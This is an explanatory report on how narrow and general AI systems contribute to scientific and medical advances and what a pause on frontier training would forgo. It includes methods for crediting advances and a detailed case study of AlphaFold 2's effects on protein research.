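# Scientific and Medical Advances from Narrow and General AI, and What a Pause on Frontier Training Would Forgo

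## What makes an AI system narrow or general?

Scientists and doctors use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, read medical scans, look for new materials and drugs, and prove theorems. The systems they use vary widely in scope and cost. A team can train a leading weather model for about ten thousand dollars, while the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which will attempt almost any task put to them in words, cost hundreds of millions to develop. People who fear where those large models are heading have proposed that governments agree to stop training more powerful ones. How much scientific and medical progress would be lost depends a good deal on which kind of system has been producing the advances.

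### Training a model and running it

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains in plain terms. A neural network consists of layers of small processing units. Numbers enter the first layer, pass along connections from layer to layer, and come out of the last as an answer. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine which answer a given input produces. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more examples, up to trillions of times. The procedure is nearly the same across fields: a language model learns to predict the next word of a passage, a DNA model the next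 letter of a genome, and a weather model the state of the atmosphere some hours later.

Developers train large general models in two stages. Pre-training uses text and images from across the internet, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or correct answers to mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. Developers then combine the trained model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters.

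Once training ends, the model's weights no longer change. Running the model means giving it a new input, such as a protein sequence, this morning's weather, or a question, and computing the output. A single run takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, and anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running the model for years. Results can also improve without a bigger model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in general models in 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from using more computation for each answer, which lets the model work through intermediate steps. The results people get from existing models could therefore keep improving even if large training runs stopped.

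### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The *Estimation* page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, describes two main ways to estimate training compute.

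The group prefers to count the operations. Each piece of training data crosses every connection once, at a cost of one multiplication and one addition, so two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, another four. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training examples × passes through the data

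For a language model, an "example" is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Where developers have not published these numbers, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips actually reach, typically 30 to 50%. OpenAI's early image generator ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days to train, on chips capable of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of top speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

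Such estimates can be rough. Epoch AI expects its firmest figures to be within a factor of three of the true value, and its most speculative ones to be within a factor of about thirty. Its figure for GPT-4 is among the speculative ones because it relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time.

Training compute is also the usual basis for defining the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page labels a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the threshold keeps rising. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the report.

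### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" can mean that an AI system learned from one kind of data, does a small range of tasks, or took little compute to train. These definitions often classify a system the same way. GPT-5 is not narrow by any of them, while GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, is narrow by all three: it learned from one weather dataset, forecasts weather, and trained for five days on 32 chips.

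Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, is an exception to this pattern. It learned only from DNA, 9.3 trillion letters of it, and has 40.3 billion weights. The rule of thumb therefore gives 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports the same figure. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts it at about 150 times the compute used for AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor. According to Brixi and colleagues, Evo 2 took two-thirds as much compute as DeepSeek V3 and five times as much as OLMo 2, both general language models. Yet Evo 2 handles only strings of A, C, G and T, while OLMo 2 can attempt a tax question or a sonnet. Evo 2 does have a wide range within DNA, since it can both estimate whether a mutation is harmful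 and write new sequences as long as a small bacterial genome.

Official definitions differ on what makes a model general. The EU's AI Act places duties on suppliers of "general-purpose" models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, though it adds that this is "not an absolute rule". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that specialised models for transcription, weather forecasting or games fall outside the definition even if they exceed the compute threshold. Evo 2 was trained with more than twenty times the threshold compute but would presumably still fall outside, since it generates DNA rather than language.

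*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, excludes narrow systems from its scope and gives self-driving cars as an example. A self-driving car takes in several kinds of sensor data, so "narrow" there must refer to the range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, classes the biology models Evo 2 and even AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt such models to other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein. That use of the term is defensible, but it groups a structure predictor with ChatGPT, so it is little help in working out what science would lose if nobody trained ChatGPT's successors.

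### Learning from nature and learning from text

A more useful contrast is where a model's knowledge comes from. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, coined the term "natural law models". In *Beyond AlphaFold* (2026), IFP defines them as scientific AI models trained on experimental data or physics-based simulations and "explicitly designed to learn the underlying natural phenomena". AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive. GenCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physics model. MatterGen, which proposes new materials, learned from quantum-mechanical calculations.

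The term "natural law model" slightly overstates what such a model learns, as IFP more or less concedes. The model need not contain any law that a physicist could write down, and it can learn false approximations. For example, GenCast was trained on a weather reconstruction made by forcing a physics model to match measurements. This process may produce data that break conservation laws, and a model trained on those data risks learning the error.

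Such a model can learn regularities that nobody has put into words. A protein chain could fold in an astronomical number of ways, too many to search. In *Introductory Notes* to an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science, James Manyika (2026) describes how AlphaFold avoided this search by learning from known structures, without computationally demanding simulations of physics. This approach depends on data. Manyika observes that many of the advances so far come from problems where data are abundant, and IFP thinks that developers have already used up most of the easy datasets.

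A general model learns mainly from what people have written, including facts, methods, arguments, computer code and many mistakes. It can therefore work on a problem that has no tidy dataset, and a user can explain the task to it in a sentence. This does not fully separate general models from narrow ones. During post-training on checkable problems, a general model also learns from whether its own proofs and programs succeed. A narrow system that reads medical scans learns from measurements, but also from human judgement, because the label "tumour" often comes from a radiologist.

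Models can also be flexible without being trained on text. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave the same puzzles to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and to Qwen3, a family of language models whose larger members were trained at a comparable scale. Each puzzle hid a rule for transforming a string of eight zeros and ones, such as reversing it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new string after seeing some worked examples. The researchers used 100 different rules and wrote the strings in DNA letters for Evo 2 and in digits for Qwen3. In both families, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples, though after one example Evo 2 did far worse than a strategy of always guessing the most common answer. Evo 2 was best at copying and local changes, while Qwen3 did better on rules that depended on a single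 digit or on a summary of the whole string. So a model trained only on DNA can learn to pick up new patterns, but that training cannot give it an understanding of a request in English or anything people know about the world beyond the genome.

Some observers expect general models to make specialised ones obsolete, citing what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson" that general methods able to use more compute tend, over time, to outperform methods that build in human knowledge of a field. IFP replies that natural law models are useful now, and that the datasets they need would be just as necessary for teaching science to a general model. The lesson is also a weaker argument for language models than it looks. Manyika reports that Sutton regards language models on their own as a dead end, because they do not learn by interacting with the world. And predicting the next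 letter across trillions of letters of DNA is itself a fairly general method, applied to one kind of data.

### Four classes and a sorting rule

IFP's term covers both AlphaFold and Evo 2 because both learned from data about nature. Their training compute differs by a factor of a hundred or more, so it helps to separate them when judging what a halt to large training runs would forgo. Four classes are enough for that purpose.

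| Class | What it learns from | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | One kind of data | One task, or a few closely related ones | AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence |
| Broad scientific model | Very large amounts of data from one science | Many tasks within that science | Evo 2 |
| General model | Mainly text, code and images from all fields | Almost any task put to it in words | GPT-5 |
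| Combined system | A general model joined to narrow tools, search programs, automatic checkers or laboratory robots | Tasks that need both the general model and the other parts | AlphaEvolve, in which language models write candidate programs, an automatic scorer grades them, and the best go back for another round |

None of the definitions is based on compute, because a training run that produced a frontier model a few years ago is ordinary today, and a system should not change class because chips got cheaper. Under these definitions, AlphaFold 3 is narrow because it was trained for one family of predictions, and it remains narrow whatever people later adapt it to do. A general model with some extra training on X-ray images is still general, since it could not exist without the large training run that came first.

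Most discoveries involve several systems, so each advance is credited to the class of system that did the step people could not previously do as well or as fast. Suppose a biologist asks a chatbot for a short program that runs AlphaFold 2 on a thousand proteins, and one of the predicted shapes reveals how a parasite enters a cell. The credit goes to a narrow system, because the prediction was the hard step and the chatbot only saved an afternoon of routine programming. If a general model reads ten thousand papers and proposes an old drug for a new disease, and a laboratory confirms the idea with narrow software that counts cells under a microscope, the credit goes to the general model, because laboratories could already count cells. AlphaEvolve's results belong to a combined system, because they depend on both the language models' proposals and the scorer that grades them, without which the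 proposals would be mostly worthless.

The rule is cruder than these examples suggest. Published accounts do not always reveal which component did the hard part. The rule also compares only AI systems, so it leaves out the crystallographers who spent decades filling the protein archive, though AlphaFold could not have existed without them.

### What a frontier pause would halt

A frontier pause is an agreed halt to training general models above a set limit on capability or compute. Its supporters fear that developers will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training, and some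 kinds of AI research, while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Existing models would normally stay in use, so science would still get whatever today's general models can contribute. The advances lost would be those that need a general model nobody has trained yet. A successor to GenCast that trained on 32 chips for five days would fall below almost any limit. Broad scientific models are a less clear case, because a compute limit would apply equally to models trained on DNA and models trained on English. Whether they could be trained would depend on how the drafters worded the limits and exemptions.

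## How can an advance be credited to a particular AI system?

Knowing which class of system did the hard step doesn't tell us how much that step was worth. The economic historian Robert Fogel faced the same problem in the 1960s when he asked what railroads had done for the American economy. Much of the freight that travelled by rail could have gone by water, so the railroads' benefit was only what they offered beyond that alternative. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, Fogel even simulated the extra canals that people would have dug had there been no railroads.

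Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines Fogel's measure as the extra amount society would have to pay to do what it does now without the innovation. If a million people get something for $8 instead of $10, the saving is $2 million. The method overstates the gain when an innovation makes something so cheap that people use far more of it. Leunig shows that it could overstate travellers' gain from passenger railways in England and Wales in 1865 by a factor of about 4.5.

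It is easy to make the same mistake with AI on a much larger scale. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that working out one protein's structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) says the public database of AlphaFold 2 predictions holds over 200 million structures. Multiplying the two figures gives $20 trillion, which nobody would have paid to work out those structures by experiment.

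### Years brought forward

In science and medicine, time is often an easier unit than money. Most advances would have come eventually by some other route, so a system's credit depends on how much sooner people got the benefit:

credit = yearly benefit × years brought forward

A hypothetical diagnostic tool saves 10,000 life-years a year, where a life-year is one extra year of life for one person. Without the tool, hospitals would have had an equally good test three years later. The credit due to the tool is therefore 30,000 life-years. If hospitals use it for thirty years, patients gain 300,000 life-years, but 270,000 of those would have come anyway.

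The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same geometry to the whole future of humanity in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He measures the value of a change as the area between two curves, one showing how things go with the change and the other how they would have gone without it. In the example, that area is a rectangle 10,000 high and three years wide. Real benefits build up gradually, but if hospitals would have adopted the later test just as gradually, the area still comes to 30,000 once both curves have levelled off.

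An AI tool should be credited only with the benefit it adds to what people would have had without it. Suppose a new tool saves 10,000 life-years a year and arrives three years before the next-best route would have produced a similar test. If an older test was already saving 6,000 life-years a year, the new tool adds only 4,000 a year, or 12,000 over the three years. If the later test would have saved only 8,000 a year, the tool also gets credit for 2,000 a year after the three years end, for as long as it remains better than the alternatives.

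A research tool can also bring forward discoveries that other people make with it. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes the extreme case, in which all progress arrives a year early and life is generally better at any given date afterwards. A single tool brings forward far less progress, and each discovery it helps with needs its own estimate of the years gained.

Those years are the hardest part to estimate. Researchers usually stop looking for a result once someone publishes it, so nobody sees how long the second discoverer would have taken. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews the indirect evidence. Several studies of academic research suggest a 2–3% chance that another team will get a given project's result first. If that chance applied every year, an abandoned idea would have a 54–67% chance of staying undiscovered for twenty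 years. The Cold War offers some support. Once contact with Soviet mathematicians resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that they had worked extensively on the kind of problem that had stumped him for two decades.

These figures are a poor guide to AI's most famous results. Taken literally, they would imply that almost any discovery was brought forward by decades, but they treat all ideas alike, and independent discovery is more common for ideas that people know will be big. Teams had been competing to predict protein structures since 1994. When many groups are pursuing a well-defined goal, a gain of a few years seems more plausible than a gain of decades. For an obscure problem that one laboratory happened to give to a chatbot, the gain could be much longer, though the yearly benefit is probably smaller.

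### Past credit and future loss

What an existing system has added is a different question from what people would lose if nobody trained a stronger one. The first compares the world with the system to a world without it, while the second assumes that people keep the system and continue to find new uses for it. If the diagnostic tool has a planned successor that would save 12,000 life-years a year instead of 10,000, patients would lose 2,000 life-years for each year the successor is delayed, because they would still have the existing tool. A model that has done almost nothing for medicine might also have a successor that does a great deal, so a thin record does not prove that a halt would do little harm.

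Health economists Philipson, Sun and colleagues argue that a complete account of the cost of drug discovery should include the benefit patients forgo when a treatment arrives late.

Because developers compete, losing one company's model may delay an advance far less than a pause on frontier training would. If two companies have models that could each find the same proof, losing one model might delay the proof by a few weeks, and disputes over credit for AI proofs are often about margins of that size. A pause would stop frontier training at every company at once. An advance that would have come from a new frontier model would then depend on existing models, narrow systems and people, and could take much longer.

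Leunig explains that growth accounting, a common way to measure a technology's contribution to the economy, in effect assumes that the people and capital the technology uses would otherwise have sat idle. It therefore gives a higher figure than a counterfactual estimate does. Without frontier models, the engineers and chips that produce them would have gone to other projects, some of them perhaps in scientific AI.

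A commenter on *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* argues that an idea's total impact is more relevant than its counterfactual impact in most contexts, such as looking for research groups to learn from. That seems right for awarding prizes and drawing lessons about method, because an inventor who beats a rival by a week has still invented the thing. Total impact is less useful to a government deciding whether to halt training, which needs to know what the halt would change.

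### Dividing credit between joint causes

Hill and Stein count about 130,000 unique proteins now in the public archive used to train AlphaFold 2. At $100,000 each, that is roughly $13 billion of laboratory work. The predictions required both the archive and the model, so a counterfactual test, which credits each contributor with whatever would not have happened without it, gives each full credit. If the advance is worth 30,000 life-years, the credit adds up to 60,000, twice the actual benefit.

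The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way to divide a joint product. Imagine the inputs arriving one at a time, note what each adds when it arrives, and average over every possible order. With two indispensable inputs (and invented numbers), the sum looks like this:

| Order of arrival | Life-years the dataset adds | Life-years the model adds |
|---|---|---|
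| Dataset first, then model | 0 | 30,000 |
| Model first, then dataset | 30,000 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The split need not be even. Suppose scientists could have gained 12,000 life-years by studying the dataset without a model. When the dataset comes first, it adds 12,000 and the model adds the remaining 18,000. When the model comes first, it adds nothing and the dataset adds all 30,000. Averaging the two orders credits the dataset with 21,000 life-years and the model with 9,000.

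Shapley shares always add up to the total, but they depend on how the inputs are listed. If the archive is counted as two indispensable halves, one American and one European, the model's share in the first example drops from 15,000 to 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

The shares can also mislead anyone deciding what to halt. If a halt had stopped the model in the first example, patients would have lost all 30,000 life-years, whatever the model's share of the credit. If two interchangeable models were the only ways to get the same benefit, each would have a Shapley value of 15,000 life-years, but patients would lose nothing unless both were halted, in which case they would lose all 30,000. It is better to estimate forgone benefit by removing everything the halt would remove and seeing how much benefit is left.

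### How researchers measure the gain

All these calculations need an estimate of the yearly benefit, and its reliability depends on how researchers made it. The simplest method is to count something, such as new protein structures or drug candidates, before and after a system's release, but other things that affect the count can change at the same time. For example, AlphaFold 2's predictions came out in July 2021, during a pandemic that had led many biologists to work on a single virus.

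Another method is to compare people who use a tool with similar people who do not. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their records before adoption, and found that those who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimentally determined structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. But people choose whether to adopt a tool, and matching cannot remove differences that the data do not record, such as money or ambition. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot rule out such differences, which may matter here. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2, and they found the field's total output of experimental structures almost unchanged.

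Ampudia Vicente and Richardson partly address the problem by also comparing the AlphaFold 2 group with researchers who adopted other leading methods, who are presumably ambitious too. The AlphaFold 2 group still submitted more structures. This comparison is more persuasive than the headline percentage, but the study infers use from citations, which may overstate how much researchers relied on the tool. Innovation Growth Lab published the study with support from AlphaFold's developer, Google DeepMind, but kept full control of the method and the report.

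A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group that a new tool affected with the change in a group that it did not. Hill and Stein used this design to compare proteins whose structures were new to science in 2021 with proteins that laboratories had already solved. The design relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and the result can depend heavily on whether "parallel" means equal growth rates or equal changes in raw numbers. In an invented example, yearly papers on the newly predicted proteins rise from 100 to 150, while papers on the already solved ones rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The first group did better in growth rate (50% against 20%) but worse in raw numbers (50 extra papers against 200). Hill and Stein assumed equal growth rates, which is sensible when one group starts with many times more papers than the other.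 The gap between the groups can also change if scientists simply move from the second group of proteins to the first, even though nobody is doing any more research.

Randomised trials are the best way to deal with self-selection. A hospital might choose at random which patients' scans go through an AI system, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. But trials are slow, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results come out. Trials are also hard to run on a tool that anyone can download, because the comparison group can download it too. At best, a trial that compares a tool with current practice measures the tool's yearly benefit. Estimating how many years earlier the benefit arrived because of the tool still requires a judgement about what rival developers or other methods would have achieved.

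### AI as a way to rank candidates

An influential view is that AI contributes to discovery by improving the order in which people try things. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, use the example of a search for a drug molecule. If a chemist can include or leave out each of 30 building blocks, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and each test costs money. A predictive model, which could be a theory, a hunch or an AI system, gives each combination a probability of success. The chemist tests the most promising combinations first, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's expected payoff no longer covers the cost of the test.

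Ranking compounds before testing them can turn an unprofitable search into a profitable one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one compound in 1,000 works, a success is worth $1 million and each test costs $10,000. Without ranking, each test has an expected payoff of only $1,000, so the search isn't worth starting. Now suppose an AI system picks 20 compounds with a 50% chance of including the one that works. If they are equally promising, each has a 2.5% chance, worth $25,000, and the search pays. The fair comparison is with the ranking a good chemist would have produced without the system, because chemists did not search blindly before AI.

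Ranking candidates only helps if someone can test them. A laboratory that can test 20 compounds a month would have one success every five months if one compound in 100 worked, and two a month if AI raised that rate to one in 10. If AI instead supplied a million extra candidates of the same quality as before, the laboratory would still have one success every five months. Agrawal and his co-authors warn that much of the potential gain may not materialise without heavy investment in testing.

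Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, extend the account to four stages: choosing a question, forming an idea, generating designs and testing them. They see the greatest promise so far in generating designs. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says a problem suits AI if it has a search space too large to exhaust, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data. People still have to decide which questions are worth asking, weigh a drug's effectiveness against its safety, and tell a real effect from a quirk of the equipment.

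The paper assumes that this need for human judgement will last for the next ten years or so, and does not rule out AI eventually matching that judgement. The assumption has held up worst in mathematics, where general models now find whole proofs and a computer can check the result. It is safer in fields where testing a result involves a laboratory or a patient.

### Counting the wrong thing

If AI mostly ranks candidates, its output is a list of things to try, and people can easily mistake a long list for many discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues describe a project in which scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that could screen porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned whether the materials it picked would bind the gas as predicted. A.J. Medford, one of the project's scientists, replied that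 the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it also means that nobody should count the candidates as new materials.

Citations are also a poor measure of benefits. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold 2 received 28.9% more citations, but that papers building on other leading methods had similar increases, which did not surprise them. Nearly a third of the papers that cite AlphaFold 2's core publications do not cite them for their methods. Citations in clinical articles are more closely connected to patient care, but they do not show that any patient's health improved.

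Press claims often mix finished results with hoped-for ones. Google DeepMind (2025) credits AlphaFold 2 with helping to reveal the shape of apolipoprotein B100, the central protein in "bad" cholesterol, and says that researchers now have the detail they need to design new preventive heart therapies. Only the structure is a finished result, so AlphaFold 2 should get no credit for the therapies until they exist and work. Forecasts by company leaders deserve at least as much caution. Agrawal and colleagues quote Hassabis as saying that AI might cut the time to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks, and point out that such optimism helps companies raise money.

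### A checklist for each advance

1. Type of system: which of the four classes did the hard step?
2. Measured gain: how large is it, in what unit, and what kind of study produced the figure?
3. Comparator: did the researchers compare the system with the best existing method, with ordinary practice, or with nothing?
4. Next-best route: how else would people have got the same benefit, and how many years later?
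5. Stage reached: is there only a prediction, or also a laboratory confirmation, routine use, or a measured benefit to people?

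## What has protein structure prediction changed?

AlphaFold 2 is the best-known example of a narrow AI system that changed a science. Its effects are unusually easy to study because researchers got its predictions almost all at once, in July 2021, and because the human task those predictions might replace is clear.

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells. Each one is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. In the most common method, a laboratory makes and purifies the protein, grows it into a crystal and fires X-rays at it, which can take years and often fails. Mohnen and Gans (2026) report in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that an American programme to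 do this on a large scale produced a publicly archived structure for fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose.

### From sequence to shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system predicts a protein's structure without determining it by experiment. The user supplies a sequence of amino acids. Software searches public databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences one per row, so that each column shows how one position in the chain varies. The most useful clue is a pair of positions that change together. If mutations at positions 20 and 85 tend to occur together, the two amino acids probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would then require a matching change in the other.

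The network works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other describes the relative position of every pair of amino acids. In each of 48 blocks of calculation, the network uses each table to update the other. Some of the calculations consider three amino acids at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

The final stage builds the shape. It starts with all the amino acids at one point, facing the same way, and then shifts and rotates each one separately. Neighbours in the chain can disconnect temporarily, which lets the network correct one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. The whole calculation then repeats a few times, with its previous output as an extra input. It produces a position for every atom except the hydrogens and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. Researchers commonly treat scores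 above 70 as good enough to use.

AlphaFold demonstrated its accuracy at CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. The judges had long considered an average score of 90 out of 100 as accurate as experiment, and Hill and Stein report that winning teams rarely scored above 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

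AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on its training data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there to publish a paper about it. The developers also had a trained network predict about 350,000 further structures, kept the ones it was most confident about, and trained a new network on these and the archive together. This improved accuracy considerably, but Jumper and colleagues say the network could already reach high accuracy from the archive alone. The contest also relied on experimenters to supply the answers.

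### What the predictions leave out

AlphaFold 2 can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison of around 100 predictions with experimental structures, which found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold 2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug or another protein, and biologists often want to know the changed shape.

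AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), partly fills this gap by predicting how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and the small molecules that make up most drugs. It also builds structures differently from its predecessor. According to *Review of AlphaFold 3*, it starts with a cloud of atoms and refines it step by step into a joint structure of all the molecules. Another review, *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction*, reports that AlphaFold 3 places small molecules on proteins significantly more accurately than traditional docking software and is notably better than its predecessor at matching antibodies to their targets. Google DeepMind had let anyone download AlphaFold 2, but it released AlphaFold 3 through a restricted server for non-commercial use. The main studies of what happened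 to research after these releases are about AlphaFold 2.

### Laboratories kept doing experiments

Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited experimental protein structures at the same rate after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021 as before, or slightly faster. Laboratories might have done fewer experiments if predictions were nearly as good and cost almost nothing. The study counted about 61,600 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates, coronavirus proteins and anything that was not a protein. Laboratories were not just finishing old projects, because more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data that researchers had collected after the release. Leading journals kept publishing the results at about the same rate.

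Overall, there is little sign that laboratories turned instead to the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they chose fell by about one point, which is tiny compared with the normal spread. However, Hill and Stein note that Qian (2026) found biologists moving away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow protein classes.

Some of this persistence could be habit, since tenured specialists may prefer to continue the work they trained for, whether or not anyone still needs it. But crystallographers did change how they work. The X-ray pattern from a crystal lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein, so crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Proteins unlike anything in the archive often had no suitable starting structure, and a prediction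 can now serve as one. Among crystal structures with no detectable relative in the archive, slightly under half used molecular replacement before AlphaFold 2, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, more than half of molecular replacements for proteins without a close relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% for proteins with one.

So predictions have so far made experiments easier without replacing them.

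### More research on neglected proteins

Most people who use protein structures do not produce them. Hill and Stein give the example of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who studies how sperm and eggs fuse. Her laboratory had shown that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein nobody had connected with reproduction. The prediction led the team to propose that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form the complex that Bouncer recognises, and further experiments supported the idea.

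To test whether such cases reflect a broader change in research, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, whose curators link each protein to the papers that add substantial knowledge about it. Only about 8% of its proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. Biologists learned little new from the predictions for those proteins, but a great deal from the predictions for the rest. Hill and Stein excluded papers that report structures and found that research on the two groups grew at similar rates from 2017 to 2020. After AlphaFold 2's release, papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to papers on solved ones, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35–40%. The economists' headline range of 15–40% covers both estimates.

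The effect on the total amount of research is less certain. Each solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one, but there were so few solved proteins that the two groups began with roughly equal numbers of papers. If all the extra work on unsolved proteins was new, protein research as a whole grew by about a tenth, but some or all of that work may have moved from solved proteins.

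It is also unclear whether AlphaFold 2 caused the shift. Papers on previously unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, as we would expect if it did. But by 2024 only about 2% of all the papers cited it, far too few to explain a relative rise of 35–40%. Either most biologists who use the predictions do not cite them, as Hill and Stein suspect, or something else contributed. A second comparison provides some evidence that AlphaFold 2 had an effect. The public database left out chains shorter than 15 amino acids, so the economists compared short proteins on either side of that cutoff. Research rose much more on the ones with predictions, but the plausible range for 2024 runs from a twofold to a 200-fold increase, so the comparison indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

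### No measured effect yet on drug research

People had the highest hopes for medicine. Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein, so an early effect should appear in chemists' tests of which molecules bind to which proteins. Hill and Stein counted these tests in ChEMBL, a database drawn from published papers and patents. They found no significant increase in tests on proteins with previously unsolved structures up to 2024. The estimate is imprecise and excludes the many tests that companies never publish.

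Hill and Stein doubt the explanation is that biologists had already solved the structures of all the promising drug targets. They cite a US government programme's estimate that as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, of which approved drugs act on only about 15%. They think it more likely that a structure alone is not enough to justify investing in a drug. Researchers must first show that the protein matters in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. That work may be under way, since papers connecting the newly predicted proteins with disease increased markedly from about 2023.

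Three years is also a short time in drug development. Researchers published the structure of an essential HIV protein in 1989 and used it to design molecules that would block the protein. The first such drug, saquinavir, won approval in 1995. Six years was exceptionally fast compared with the usual 10 to 15, and was possible because regulators sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. The absence of an effect by 2024 is therefore weak evidence about what AlphaFold 2 will eventually do for patients, though on this evidence nobody can yet credit it with a measured improvement in health.

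### Adopters and the whole field

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found a 45–49% higher rate of submissions among researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 than among other biologists. This seems to conflict with a steady rate of experiments, but self-selection may explain part of the difference.

The tool could also have a large effect on its users while barely changing the total number of structures deposited. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 were associated with papers citing AlphaFold 2. If the tool had raised output in that fifth of the field by 47%, total deposits would have been only about 7% higher than without it, an increase that would be easy to miss in a series that fluctuates from quarter to quarter.

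Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 2 users see an increase of "over 40%" in their submissions of novel experimental structures. The study's own figure of 45–49% is for experimental structures of all kinds. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson measured novelty separately, and found that adopters' structures tended to be less similar to known ones. These structures were also less sharply resolved. Reassuringly, Sun and colleagues found that structures citing AlphaFold 2 fit their data less well on average, but no worse than other structures made from equally poor data, so biologists seem to be using the tool on harder proteins.

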